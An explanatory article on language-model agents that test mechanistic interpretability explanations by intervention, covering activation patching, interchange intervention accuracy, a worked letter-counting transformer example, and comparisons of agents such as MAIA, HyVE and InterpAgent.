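# Language model agents that test interpretability explanations by intervention

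## What an explanation of a component claims, and how an intervention tests it

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies the internal parts of a trained neural network to work out which algorithm it runs. Its findings are usually short written explanations, such as that one neuron detects dates or that another part copies the previous word. An explanation like this normally makes a causal claim. If it is right, changing that part should change the output in a particular way, and a researcher can test this by making the change and observing the output.

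Researchers have begun to use language model agents for this check. An agent here is a language model that makes a plan, calls tools such as a Python interpreter, and uses the results to choose its next step. Given an explanation, it can write and run code that intervenes on the network under study (the target model), then decide whether the results support the explanation. The main measurements of how well agents do this date from 2026 and come from small benchmarks.

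### The parts of a transformer

The target models are transformers, the design behind most current language models. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a long list of numbers for each token's position. Every layer reads from these lists and adds its output to them. Together, the lists form the residual stream, which *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes as a type of memory that earlier layers use to pass information to later ones.

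Attention layers move information between positions. Each contains several attention heads that work in parallel. At a given position, a head computes a weight for every position it can read from, takes a weighted average of what it reads, and adds the result to the stream at the given position. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer works on each position separately. It passes the list at that position through a set of simple units called neurons and adds the result back. Each neuron produces a single number, its activation, which is high on some inputs and low or zero on others.

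A component is any part of a model that a researcher can intervene on separately, such as a neuron, an attention head or a whole MLP layer. A circuit is a set of connected components that together produce a behaviour.

### A transformer that counts one letter

One example is a two-layer transformer whose only task is to output, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that equal "x". For the sequence c, x, a, x, the outputs are 0, 1/2, 1/3, 2/4.

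Lindner and colleagues did not have to guess how their version of this model works, because they generated its weights from a program. Tracr is a compiler that turns short human-readable programs into transformers, and this program has three lines. The first sets a mark at every position, 1 if the token is "x" and 0 if it is anything else. The second selects the positions to look back at, which are all those up to and including the current one. The third averages the marks over the selected positions. In the compiled network the first MLP layer carries out the first line and an attention head in the next layer carries out the other two. Writing m₁, m₂ and so on for the marks, the output at position t is

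(m₁ + m₂ + … + mₜ) / t

For c, x, a, x the marks are 0, 1, 0, 1, and the running averages come out as above. (The network also puts a start marker in front of the sequence, which the fraction leaves out.)

Compiled networks are unrealistic because most of their weights are zero. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, therefore trained more realistic transformers to follow the same programs. They gave these models spare components that the program doesn't use, and penalised the model during training whenever swapping a spare component's activations changed the output. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, included the retrained running-fraction model in AgenticInterpBench, a benchmark of 84 small transformers with known component roles, and wrote reference explanations for its two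 working components. Their explanations are roughly that the first MLP computes a feature that indicates whether the token at each position is "x", and that the head aggregates the fraction by attending over previous positions.

### Why correlation is not enough

The easiest way to reach an explanation like that is by observation. Running a few hundred sequences through the network and recording the output of the first MLP might show that the output jumps whenever the token is "x". This is a good reason to suspect that the MLP detects "x", but it doesn't show whether anything later in the network uses the signal.

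In the compiled version of the model, one of the residual stream's 14 dimensions carries a signal that nothing uses after the first MLP. This dimension, which Lindner and colleagues label "tokens:x", holds a 1 at every "x" and a 0 elsewhere, from the input to the last layer. After the first MLP, a second dimension holds the marks, which follow the same pattern, so observation alone can't distinguish the two dimensions from that point on. But the head averages the marks. Going by the program, erasing "tokens:x" after the first MLP has read it would leave every output unchanged, while erasing the marks would remove the count. A whole component can also go unused. For example, a spare neuron might be active at every "x" but have no effect on the output because it writes its signal where no later component reads it.

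Large trained networks also have components like this. Khan and colleagues kept two late attention heads in a circuit that adds three numbers in the language model Llama-3-8B. The heads look important under the logit lens, a probe that translates a component's output directly into the answer it points towards, but intervening on them had only a weak effect.

### Three ways to interfere

The bluntest intervention is ablation, which replaces a component's output with an uninformative value. Setting the first MLP's output to zero removes the marks, so the head averages only zeros and the model outputs 0, 0, 0, 0. (These values, and the ones below, follow from the program. A trained network would come close to them but not match them exactly.) Mean ablation uses the component's average output over many inputs as the replacement. If a quarter of all tokens in the data are "x", every position receives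 a mark of 1/4 and the model outputs 1/4 at every position. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider the mean slightly more principled than zero, since zero has no special meaning inside a network.

Either kind of ablation can show that the MLP matters, but neither shows much about what it does. A rival explanation is that the first MLP writes the finished running fraction and the later head just passes it along. This is possible in principle because the first layer has its own attention heads, which could gather the counts. Zeroing the MLP would give 0, 0, 0, 0 under this explanation too.

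Activation patching is more selective. It replaces a component's output on one input with the same component's output on a different input. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, break the procedure into three runs. The first is a clean run, say on "The Eiffel Tower is in", which saves the activations. The second is a corrupted run on "The Colosseum is in". The third repeats the corrupted run with one component's activation restored from the clean one. If the third run produces "Paris" and the second did not, the restored component probably matters for the answer. They put the effect on a scale:

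effect = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Here each term measures how strongly the model favours the clean answer, so an effect of 0 means that the patch restored nothing and 1 means that it restored everything. The same calculation works for the running fraction. If the clean input is c, x, a, x and the corrupted input is c, c, a, x, the final outputs are 2/4 and 1/4. Restoring the first MLP's clean output at the second position returns the corrupted run's final output to 2/4, so the effect is 1.

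What a patch tests depends on its direction. Patching clean activations into a corrupted run, which Heimersheim and Nanda call denoising, tests whether a component is sufficient to restore a behaviour. Patching the other way, called noising, tests whether the component is necessary to maintain it. The two tests can identify different components, though people tend to treat them as mirror images. Suppose either of two heads is enough to produce a behaviour. Noising one changes nothing because the other still produces the behaviour, so a researcher could wrongly conclude that the first head plays no part. Denoising either head restores the behaviour, so it identifies both. If the behaviour needs both heads, denoising them one at a time misses them, but noising finds them. Researchers have found backup heads like those in the first case in language models, though they usually compensate only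 partly. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which the backup made up about 70% of the lost contribution.

The choice of the second input matters at least as much. Patching the MLP's output from a, x, a, x into c, x, a, x changes no output, although the MLP does all of the marking, because the two sequences have identical marks. Patching can only reveal components that process a difference between the inputs. The way an input is corrupted can also affect the result. When Zhang and Nanda looked for the MLP layers that recall facts in GPT-2 XL, adding random noise to the subject of the sentence produced a peak two to five times as high as swapping in a similar subject did. Patching results should therefore be reported with the inputs and method used.

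### Predicting the result in advance

Many papers, including both of Nanda's, use "interchange intervention" as another name for activation patching. The term is more useful if reserved for patches where a stated high-level algorithm determines the expected output before anyone runs the network.

The procedure needs a base input, a source input and a variable in the algorithm. Gupta and colleagues define the intervention as running the model on the base input while the chosen variable takes the value it would have had on the source input. The researcher does this once in the algorithm, which gives the prediction, and once in the network, on the component that is supposed to hold the variable, and then compares the two outputs. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) works through a case in which they disagree. The known causal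 model yields "true" for a certain swap but the network's output differs, so the proposed match between the two fails.

One test of the running-fraction model uses the base c, x, a, x and the source x, a, c, c, and replaces only the base's first mark with the source's. The marks become 1, 1, 0, 1, so the program predicts the outputs 1, 1, 2/3, 3/4. Neither sequence gives those outputs by itself, so the model is unlikely to match the prediction by accident. The test also distinguishes the two explanations that ablation could not.

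| Intervention while the model reads c, x, a, x | Output if the MLP marks "x" and the head averages | Output if the MLP writes the finished fraction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 1/2, 1/3, 2/4 | 0, 1/2, 1/3, 2/4 |
| MLP output set to zero everywhere | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| MLP output at position 1 taken from x, a, c, c | 1, 1, 2/3, 3/4 | 1, 1/2, 1/3, 2/4 |

A single swap is weak evidence, so researchers run many. They usually report interchange intervention accuracy, which *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) defines as the proportion of interchange interventions on which the network and the high-level model produce the same output. Gupta and colleagues trained their main models until this accuracy reached 100% on held-out inputs.

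A perfect score does not rule out every error in an explanation. Gupta and colleagues describe a small network that computes 3x + 2, in which the component matched to the algorithm passes every swap but unmatched components still influence the output, which is why they penalised the unmatched components. A swap also cannot distinguish a mark on every "x" from a mark on everything except "x", because both carry the same information and a later head could use either.

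### From labels to experiments

Language models were first used in this work to label neurons. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 passages of text with a neuron's activation on each token, and GPT-4 wrote a short label describing what the neuron responds to. They then simulated the activations expected from the label and scored it by how well these matched the real ones. They labelled 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, and just over 1,000 of the labels (roughly one in three hundred) scored 0.8 or better.

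People had traditionally inspected neurons by hand, and OpenAI automated the work because this is hard to do for networks with tens or hundreds of billions of parameters. The research group EleutherAI has since estimated the cost of labelling 1.5 million GPT-2 features (patterns of activation, extracted by a separate tool) at $1,300 with Llama 3.1, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods.

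However, labels based only on observing a neuron's activations don't establish what the neuron causes. OpenAI conceded that even high-scoring explanations might be "simply describing a correlation", and that its method left out a neuron's downstream effects. In its example, a neuron that activates on full stops could be preparing a capital letter for the next word or advancing a count of sentences, and the label would be the same in either case. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested the GPT-4 labels by observation and by intervention. The observational test checked whether a label picked out all and only the inputs that activate the neuron. The intervention test checked whether the neuron was a causal mediator of the concept in its label. Even the most confident labels showed little or no causal efficacy.

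OpenAI had said the next step was for models to "form, test, and iterate on fully general hypotheses" as a researcher does. By 2026 software could find many circuits automatically, but Khan and colleagues observed that explaining the components was still a slow, largely manual loop of guessing and testing. Their agent HyVE runs that loop itself, including writing the intervention code.

An agent that does this must translate the explanation into an experiment, which a labeller never has to do, because an English sentence does not specify one. This translation, called formalization here, requires choosing an intervention, a set of inputs, a predicted result and a rule for rejecting the explanation. If the agent formalizes the claim incorrectly, for instance by patching between two sequences with identical marks as in the example above, it may reject a true explanation because of an experiment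 that could not have changed the output.

An experiment may test only part of an explanation. The explanation of the head in the running-fraction model contains several subclaims that can be tested separately: the head reads the marks, gives every earlier position equal weight, and writes the average. If ablating the head makes the model's fractions wrong, that result is consistent with all of these subclaims, but also with a head that weights positions unequally. A weakened test is an experiment that can succeed even though part of the explanation is false. An agent can run one without any coding errors and still report that the whole explanation passed.

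## How the agents are built

Every agent below uses a general-purpose language model to choose experiments and interpret the results. The agent can run only the experiments that its tools allow. Some agents can write and run arbitrary code, while others are limited to a short list of functions. Some tools can change a component inside the target model, and others can change only the model's input.

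### Changing the input and recording a neuron

*A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) introduced MAIA, an early agent of this kind built to explain neurons in image-recognition networks. MAIA uses GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that reads images as well as text. GPT-4V receives a description of the available functions and a request, such as to describe one neuron in an image classifier. It responds with Python programs that can use the functions in any combination. An interpreter runs each program and returns the resulting images and numbers, and the loop continues until GPT-4V can answer the request.

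Most of the functions supply images. One fetches the 15 images from a standard photograph collection that activate the neuron most strongly, and MAIA often starts with this function. Others generate a new image from a text prompt or edit an existing one. Another function records the neuron's activation on any list of images and highlights the regions that activated it most. If a neuron seems to respond to bow ties, for instance, MAIA can compare its activation on an image of a pet wearing a bow tie with its activation on an image of a child wearing one. MAIA can also have a new instance of GPT-4V describe the results without access to the earlier experiments. Rott Shaham and colleagues added this option to limit confirmation bias.

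"A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent" describes MAIA's image edits as causal interventions on the input. These edits can show what makes a neuron activate, but none of the supplied tools changes the neuron's own output. MAIA could therefore establish that a neuron responds to bow ties on any wearer without finding out whether the classifier uses that neuron to recognise bow ties.

Real neurons have no known correct description to check against, so Rott Shaham and colleagues also built 85 synthetic ones from software that finds named objects in images. A synthetic neuron's "activation" is the software's confidence that a concept is present. Some of these neurons respond to a single concept, such as stripes. Others respond to either of two concepts (trains or instruments), or to one concept only when another is present (a dog with a leash). Human judges chose which of two descriptions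 was closer to the true label. They preferred MAIA's descriptions in 73% of trials against MILAN, an older system that labels a fixed set of images in one pass. Against human experts who used the same tools, MAIA won 53% of trials, barely above chance. The experts beat MILAN in 83% of trials, though they described only a quarter of the neurons.

MAIA's results improved when a better image generator replaced the original, so its tools had partly limited its performance. The backbone model also had faults. Rott Shaham and colleagues found that MAIA still needed human supervision, partly because it drew conclusions from small samples.

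### Patching through fixed functions

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, March 2026) describes an agent that can intervene on a component directly. The agent is built on Claude Opus 4.1 and analyses the components of a known circuit one at a time. Before it runs any experiment on a component, it receives 20 prompts from the task, the token position of interest, and attention patterns and logit lens results for 10 of the prompts.

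Here, Claude requests calls to four functions instead of writing arbitrary code, and a separate program executes the calls. One function returns the tokens of a prompt with their positions, another returns the weights an attention head gives to each position, and a third returns the logit lens reading of a component. The fourth performs activation patching.

The agent still has a lot of freedom, because it can write its own prompts. In one task, the target model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". The agent wrote a version in which a company sends a proposal to a client, to test whether a head was tracking grammatical roles or something specific to people and giving.

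The documentation for the patching function uses an example to explain how to interpret the results. The target model reads "The capital city of France is Paris. The capital city of Italy is". A second prompt has the same form but begins with Austria and Vienna. The agent replaces a component's output at "Italy" with its output at "Austria" from the second prompt. If "Vienna" becomes more likely, the component carries the country's identity. If "Paris" becomes more likely, it carries the country's position, because Austria and France each come first in their own prompts.

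A patch may change nothing because both prompts gave the component the same information, as with the identical marks in the running-fraction example. Under the recipe, the agent should therefore try several kinds of second prompt before it dismisses a component.

In each round, the agent analyses the latest results, states three to five hypotheses that could explain them (the prompt specifies two to five), and proposes the next experiments with a reason for each. The prompt makes patching compulsory, with "MUST" in capitals, but the run ends when the agent returns a final hypothesis without calling another function, whether or not it has done any patching. Across six tasks, the agent made 6,382 calls, averaging 14.2 calls and 4.5 rounds per component. After these runs, Claude groups the components by shared function without further experiments.

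Fixed functions prevent many coding mistakes, but they limit which hypotheses the agent can test. The agent is told to test whether "ablating or modifying" a component changes the prediction, yet none of the four functions performs an ablation. The patching function also returns a separate result for each component on its list, so the agent can't use it to test whether one head backs up another, which requires intervening on both at once.

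Haklay and colleagues compared the agent with a one-shot version that received a standard batch of results and wrote its explanation in a single pass. The one-shot version's explanations matched published ones about as well as the agent's did, although it could not follow up a surprising result.

### Writing the intervention code

HyVE, which Khan and colleagues published in June 2026, writes its own experiments. The backbone receives the layout of the target model, the list of components in the circuit and up to five example inputs with their outputs, but no description of the task. It has three tools, two for listing and reading files and one for running Python. The files contain ready-made functions for ablation, activation patching and interchange interventions. The backbone can call these functions, write its own code, or do both.

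For each component, HyVE begins with observation. It writes a plan, turns the plan into code and summarises the results, and the prompt forbids interventions at this stage. It then states a hypothesis, which should specify what the component computes, which tokens or positions it works on and what it contributes to later components. Next, it writes a short validation plan that describes the experiment and the result to expect if the hypothesis is correct. The prompt requires the experiment to contain at least one causal intervention. After running the code, HyVE must either support or refute the hypothesis, and the prompt tells it to prefer "refute" if the result is ambiguous.

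HyVE, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as its backbone, first compared the outputs of the running-fraction model's first MLP on different letters. The output for "x" was about 2.65 away from the outputs for the other letters, which were at most 0.07 away from each other. HyVE proposed that the MLP was a yes-or-no detector for "x". It tested this by swapping the MLP's outputs between "x" and other letters in both directions. The effects were about 0.97 and 0.99, where 1 would be a complete change, so HyVE accepted the hypothesis.

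The backbone uses a refuted hypothesis to inform its next attempt. This happened when HyVE, again with Claude Sonnet 4.6, studied the Llama-3-8B circuit that adds three numbers. HyVE first proposed that one attention head was the main carrier of the third number, but rejected this when ablating the head caused no drop in accuracy. It then proposed that the head was a backup for two others, and ablated all three together. Accuracy fell significantly further, in agreement with the role that Khan and colleagues had worked out by hand. The fixed functions described earlier offer no direct way to run that second test.

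HyVE has a small budget of five code runs per stage and three hypotheses per component, which allows at most 20 runs per component if each hypothesis gets its own five. Variables don't carry over between runs. After an error, the backbone receives the error message and can revise the code, but once it has used its five attempts it must reach a verdict with the evidence it has. This limit matters in practice because even GPT-5.4, whose validation plans human raters scored highest, completed only 52% of its code runs without an error.

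If HyVE rejects all three hypotheses, it keeps the latest as a tentative explanation and moves to the next component, so an unsupported hypothesis can end up in the final account. After covering every component, it assigns each one a role from a list of five and describes what the whole circuit does. Khan and colleagues withhold the list until this point so that the labels don't restrict HyVE's hypotheses.

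The cost depends heavily on the backbone. These are their estimates for the full benchmark of 84 tasks:

| Backbone | Input tokens | Output tokens | Total cost | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 34.49 million | 2.94 million | $147.55 | $1.76 |
| GPT-5.4 | 16.73 million | 2.38 million | $77.47 | $0.92 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12.77 million | 0.69 million | $33.81 | $0.40 |
| Qwen-3-Coder-30B | 18.64 million | 1.31 million | no API charge | about 10 GPU-hours in total |

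The three paid models cost between about $0.21 and $0.91 for each of the benchmark's 163 components. The more expensive models did not reliably give better answers. Gemini was the cheapest of the three and described the tasks most accurately.

### Refining explanations with activation scores

*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, May 2026) describes InterpAgent, a system that mainly explains features from a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a large set. In InterpAgent, a supervisor passes requests to two subagents. One searches for features that distinguish groups of prompts, such as Spanish text from text in other languages. The other, like MAIA, refines explanations mostly by varying the input and recording activations.

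The refining subagent starts with one or more candidate explanations. For each candidate, it writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature if the explanation is right, and 12 matched controls that should not. It runs these through the target model and calculates seven scores.

Two of the scores use the recorded activations directly. They are the p-value of a t-test between the two groups and Cohen's d, which is the difference between the group averages divided by their pooled standard deviation. Four scores depend on the judgement of a language model, which might, for example, use the explanation to sort activating prompts from the rest. The remaining score measures how close the explanation is in meaning to the activating prompts compared with the controls. The subagent ranks the candidates on every score and then averages the ranks:

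average rank = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r₇) / 7

The backbone examines the weakest scores, writes revised explanations and repeats the process. The subagents share a Python environment, but scoring follows this fixed procedure. The loop stops after a set number of rounds, up to four in the main experiment. It can stop earlier if the same explanation still ranks first, the average rank improves by less than 0.5 and new controls produce no counterexamples. If two explanations with different meanings score similarly, InterpAgent reports both and flags the feature as polysemantic, meaning it responds to unrelated things.

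None of the seven scores measures how the feature affects the target model's output. InterpAgent can test this by steering, which strengthens or suppresses the feature while the model generates text. When Marin-Llobet and Ferrando strengthened a Spanish-language feature in Gemma-2-2B, the model continued "Hello, my name is" with Carlos and the University of Costa Rica instead of Michael and the University of Iowa. But steering is optional and by default doesn't affect the ranking, so an explanation can rank first without any test of what the feature causes.

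In the main experiment, the same backbone model wrote the one-shot explanation and the refined ones. A refined explanation ranked first for 63.5% of 1,600 features with GPT-4o mini, 79.2% of 300 features with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83.3% of 60 features with Claude 4 Sonnet.

These percentages are weaker evidence than they appear. The scores used to pick the winner also guided the revisions, so the refined explanations had several chances to raise their scores on the same test. There are also up to four refined explanations for each one-shot explanation. If all five were equally good and ranked at random, a refined one would come first 80% of the time. Gemini is at about that level, and Claude's 83.3% is 50 of 60 features, where chance would give 48. GPT-4o mini is well below 80%, and its one-shot explanation came first more often than the explanation from any single round of refinement.

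Some refinements look like real improvements. One feature had a one-shot label about knowledge of technology and troubleshooting, but the agent found that the feature responded to informal French. The test prompts for the original label produced no difference in activation (d = 0), while those for the best refined version gave d = 2.53. To find out how often refinement improves a label, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando could have chosen one refined explanation per feature and compared it with the one-shot label on new prompts.

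*Automating Interpretability with Agents*, a report on the forum LessWrong, describes weaker results from a similar design. The researchers checked explanations of 50 Gemma-2 features by hand and judged that 38% failed, for example because they were too broad or described an input pattern when the feature was about the output. They then built an agent that could test hypotheses, steer the model and refine its explanations. The agent's scores only matched those of Delphi, EleutherAI's non-agentic labelling software. Human experts scored worse than both, so the scores may not reflect what people look for in an explanation.

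Some independent evidence supports InterpAgent's search subagent. Other researchers had identified by hand four neurons that help a small transformer for Python code close quotation marks, and the search found two of them. One neuron it missed responds to both single and double quotes, so that neuron could not distinguish the groups of prompts that Marin-Llobet and Ferrando used. They also ran the refining subagent on 14 neurons from this model, and its explanations predicted activation with an average accuracy of 75%.

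Refinement is cheap in absolute terms. With GPT-4o mini, it took 13 calls and about three minutes per feature and cost $0.006, while a one-shot explanation took one call and cost $0.0002. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando project a cost of about $0.12 per feature with GPT-5.4. The same projection gives $0.002 for GPT-4o mini, a third of the cost they measured, so larger models could also cost more than projected.

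### General coding agents

Researchers can also use an ordinary coding agent for this work. *You and Your Research Agent*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, describes lessons from several months of doing so. Goodfire found that the most important tool was access to Jupyter notebooks, where code runs in separate cells and variables stay in memory between them. An agent can save activations in one cell and patch them into the model in the next, whereas HyVE has to do both in a single run.

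Goodfire released a basic version of the tool along with a set of interpretability tasks. The public package, Goodfire's *Scribe*, connects notebooks to three coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. ZenML's *AI Agents for Interpretability Research* reports that Scribe is also the name of Goodfire's main in-house agent for experiments, and that the company's work extends to models for genomics and materials science. Goodfire has since begun selling Silico, a research platform it first built for itself. Silico costs $1,000 a month, according to The Cognitive Revolution's podcast episode *Thinking in Silico*.

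An agent working in a notebook may not intervene on the model unless it is required to. Khan and colleagues ran Claude Code on 31 of their tasks with the same information as HyVE but no set workflow. Both systems used Claude Sonnet 4.6. Claude Code performed a causal intervention in only 15 tasks. In 12 it relied on observation alone, and in the other 4 it inferred the task from the examples without loading the target model. Its task descriptions were still as accurate as HyVE's, so readers couldn't have told from the descriptions alone which ones had been tested by experiment.

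### Comparison of the four designs

| | MAIA (2024) | Agent of Haklay and colleagues (March 2026) | HyVE (June 2026) | InterpAgent (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What goes in | A request about a neuron in a vision model | A component, a token position and 20 prompts | A circuit's components and up to five input-output examples | A feature and candidate explanations, or groups of prompts to search with |
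| Main tools | Image generation and editing, activation recording | Logit lens, attention patterns, activation patching | Python, with helper functions for interventions | Test prompts, activation recording, seven scores, steering |
| Free code or fixed functions | Free Python | Fixed functions | Free Python | Fixed scoring procedure in a Python environment |
| Intervention on the component | None among the supplied tools | Compulsory under the prompt | Compulsory under the prompt | Optional |
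| When it stops | When it can answer the request | When it gives a final hypothesis and calls no function | After one supported hypothesis or three refuted ones, for each component | After a set number of rounds, or earlier if the best explanation is stable |

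## Turning a written explanation into a prediction that can fail

HyVE instructs its backbone to give a "precise, falsifiable hypothesis" about each component. The backbone writes a sentence or two of English, which it must then formalize. According to *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026), a falsifiable claim about the internal cause of a model's error needs a stable part of the network to intervene on, predictable effects, and clear criteria for success or failure. The paper finds that many current explanations don't meet these requirements.

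HyVE's explanation of the first MLP in the running-fraction model is more specific than most. It describes the MLP as a binary "is x" detector that writes a position-invariant signal at every position. The signal is positive if the token is "x" and "near-zero/negative" if it isn't. Several of these claims could be wrong while the rest are right, so the first step in formalizing the hypothesis is to separate them.

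1. Split the explanation into subclaims. There are at least four here: later components use the MLP's output to find out whether a token is "x", the MLP treats all other letters alike, its signal for "x" is the same wherever the "x" stands, and it does this at every position.
2. Name the component and the variable it carries. The component is the MLP's output at one position, and the variable is the mark for that position.
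3. Choose pairs of inputs that differ in this variable and in as little else as possible. The sequences c, x, a, x and c, c, a, x differ only in the mark at position 2.
4. State the intervention. The agent runs the model on c, x, a, x, but replaces the MLP's output at position 2 with its output at position 2 on c, c, a, x.
5. Predict the output. This patch removes the mark at position 2, which leaves 0, 0, 0, 1. The model should therefore output 0, 0, 0, 1/4 instead of 0, 1/2, 1/3, 2/4.
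6. Say which results would reject the subclaim. If the outputs stay the same, nothing later relies on the MLP's output to find that "x". If they become 0, 0, 1/3, 2/4, the patch changed only its own position, as it would if the MLP wrote the finished fraction.

The rejection rule is easy to skip. HyVE's validation plan has no field for a result that would count against the hypothesis, so the backbone can decide what would count after it sees the results. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), a study of small language models, argues for setting numerical thresholds before the analysis. Without them, a researcher whose claim fails can quietly replace it with a weaker one.

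### What HyVE's two patches tested

Because a trained network only approximates these values, the agent needs a measure of how close it came. The usual one is a normalized effect, which applies the earlier patching scale, where 1 is a complete change, to a base and a source input:

normalized effect = (patched − base) / (source − base)

Here "base" is the model's output on the original input, "source" is its output on the input that supplies the activation, and "patched" is its output after the swap. For the final position in the example, the base is 2/4 and the source is 1/4.

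HyVE's two patches, from "x" to "c" and back, had effects of about 0.97 and 0.99. If HyVE calculated these effects this way on the two sequences above, an effect of 0.97 would mean a final output of about 0.258, compared with the program's prediction of 0.25.

The formula can mislead if the two inputs differ in more than the chosen variable. An earlier example patched position 1 of the sequence c, x, a, x, using x, a, c, c as the source, and predicted a final output of 3/4. The source sequence's final output is 1/4, so a patch that produced exactly the predicted output would have a normalized effect of −1. For such a pair, the agent should replace the source output in the formula with the predicted output.

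Effects this close to 1 are strong evidence that the rest of the network uses the MLP's output to distinguish "x" from "c". The other parts of the hypothesis need different patches:

| Part of the hypothesis | Patch while the model reads c, x, a, x | Predicted output | Tested by HyVE's patches? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later components use the "is x" signal | Position 2 from c, c, a, x | 0, 0, 0, 1/4 | Yes |
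| "Binary" | Position 3 from c, x, c, x | 0, 1/2, 1/3, 2/4 (no change) | In part: "x" against "c", but not "a" against "c" |
| "Position-invariant" | Output at position 2 copied to position 3 | 0, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 | Only if the patches moved outputs between positions |
| "At every position" | The first patch repeated at each position, such as position 4 from c, x, a, c | 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 for position 4 | Not shown: one figure for each direction, none for each position |

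HyVE had observational evidence for "binary", since the MLP's outputs for letters other than "x" were almost identical. A patch between "a" and "c" would confirm that the remaining difference has no effect. Code that fails to patch anything would also produce "no change", so this test is informative only alongside one that should change the output.

The evidence for "position-invariant" is weaker. The MLP could write a different signal for "x" at each position, and the later head could still read all of them correctly. Swapping outputs between two sequences at the same position would then give an effect near 1 every time. Only copying an output to another position could reveal the difference.

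HyVE's phrase "near-zero/negative" is hard to test because it allows two different results. If the signal for "a" is near zero, setting the MLP's output to zero at position 3 should change nothing, but if the signal is clearly negative, the same ablation could change the fraction.

Khan and colleagues rate this validation plan as testing all the claims in the hypothesis. That rating is reasonable for the shortened hypothesis they quote, which describes a binary "is x" feature detector, but it is too generous for the full hypothesis.

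### An earlier translation by hand

Researchers had to turn written explanations into testable predictions before agents did. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Jing Huang and colleagues converted GPT-4's labels for neurons in GPT-2 XL into predictions about activations and the effects of patching.

In the observational test, each label stands for a set of strings. "Years between 2000 and 2003" becomes the set "2000", "2001", "2002", "2003", and the prediction is that the neuron activates on those strings and on no others in the test data. The label is wrong if the neuron doesn't activate on "2001" or if it activates on "pizza".

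Jing Huang and colleagues tested 300 neurons whose labels had scored at least 0.8 in OpenAI's evaluation. They used GPT-3.5 to produce strings that fit each label, and searched a large body of text for strings that activated the neuron. On average, a neuron activated on 64% of the strings that fit its label (the precision), and the label covered 50% of the strings that activated the neuron (the recall). The average F1 score, which combines the two, was 0.56, compared with 0 for labels paired with random neurons. One neuron labelled "years, specifically four-digit years" activated on 1959 in one sentence but not on 2003 in another.

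These labels had scored well because OpenAI's evaluation rarely included inputs that would have revealed their errors. It used ten text excerpts per neuron, five with the strongest activations and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron activates only on "2000" but its label is "2000 and 2001". The mistake can lower the score only if one of the five random excerpts contains "2001", which is unlikely when they are drawn from a large body of text.

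The intervention test needed a task that depends on the concept in the label and that the model always gets right. To test for the concept of a year, the prompt could be "The year after 2023 is". If a neuron carries the year, patching in the activation it has on "The year after 2000 is" should make the model answer 2001. Jing Huang and colleagues built two such tasks for each of several common concepts, including numbers, verbs and locations. These concepts covered about 80,000 of the labels. They ranked the neurons by how confident GPT-4's method was that the label applied, and patched the top 1%, 6%, 12% and so on. For comparison, they patched random neurons and the neurons whose activations best tracked the concept.

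Neurons chosen by GPT-4's labels changed the output about as often as random ones. Number neurons changed it more often than random ones, but far less often than neurons chosen by their activations. Patching a single neuron did not change the model's behaviour as predicted in any task tested. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons that best tracked a concept, which is still hundreds of neurons, accounted for 80% of the effect.

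This test was arguably too strict, because it treated a description of what activates a neuron as a claim that the neuron carries the concept through to the output. A neuron that responds to years but contributes only a small share of the answer would fail, even though its label is accurate. Patching whole groups of neurons partly addresses this problem, and the labels did poorly there too. Still, a formalization can be stronger or weaker than the original explanation, and when it is stronger, a failure may not count against what the explanation was meant to say.

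Some labels were too vague to translate with confidence. One read "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which might or might not include question marks. More than 30% of the labels contained the phrase "related to". The labelling method offered no way to ask what a label meant. Jing Huang and colleagues suggested writing explanations in an existing formal language instead, such as a programming language.

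### Stating the algorithm

The agent could follow that suggestion by writing the explanation as a program and testing it with interchange interventions. For the running fraction, it could use the three-line program from the first section. It would also have to supply an alignment, which *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) defines as pairing each variable in the algorithm with a part of the network and mapping the values of that part to values of the variable. In this example, the alignment pairs the mark at each position with the first MLP's output at that position and specifies which outputs count as 1 and which as 0.

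The result is the interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA:

IIA = (1 / |D|) × Σ [ N(b, C ← s) = A(b, V ← s) ]

D is a set of pairs, each with a base input b and a source input s. N(b, C ← s) is the network's output on b with component C's activation replaced by its activation on s. A(b, V ← s) is the algorithm's output on b with variable V's value replaced by its value on s. The square brackets equal 1 if the two outputs match and 0 otherwise, so the sum counts the matches. For outputs like fractions, the agent must also specify how close two outputs must be to match.

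A model can solve its task perfectly and still have an IIA below 100%. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) gives the example of a network that is correct on all four combinations of two true-or-false inputs. Pairing each of the four base inputs with each of the four source inputs gives 16 ordered pairs, and swapping either of two variables in each pair gives 32 interventions. The network's output differs from the algorithm's on 6 of them, so its IIA is 26/32, or 81.25%.

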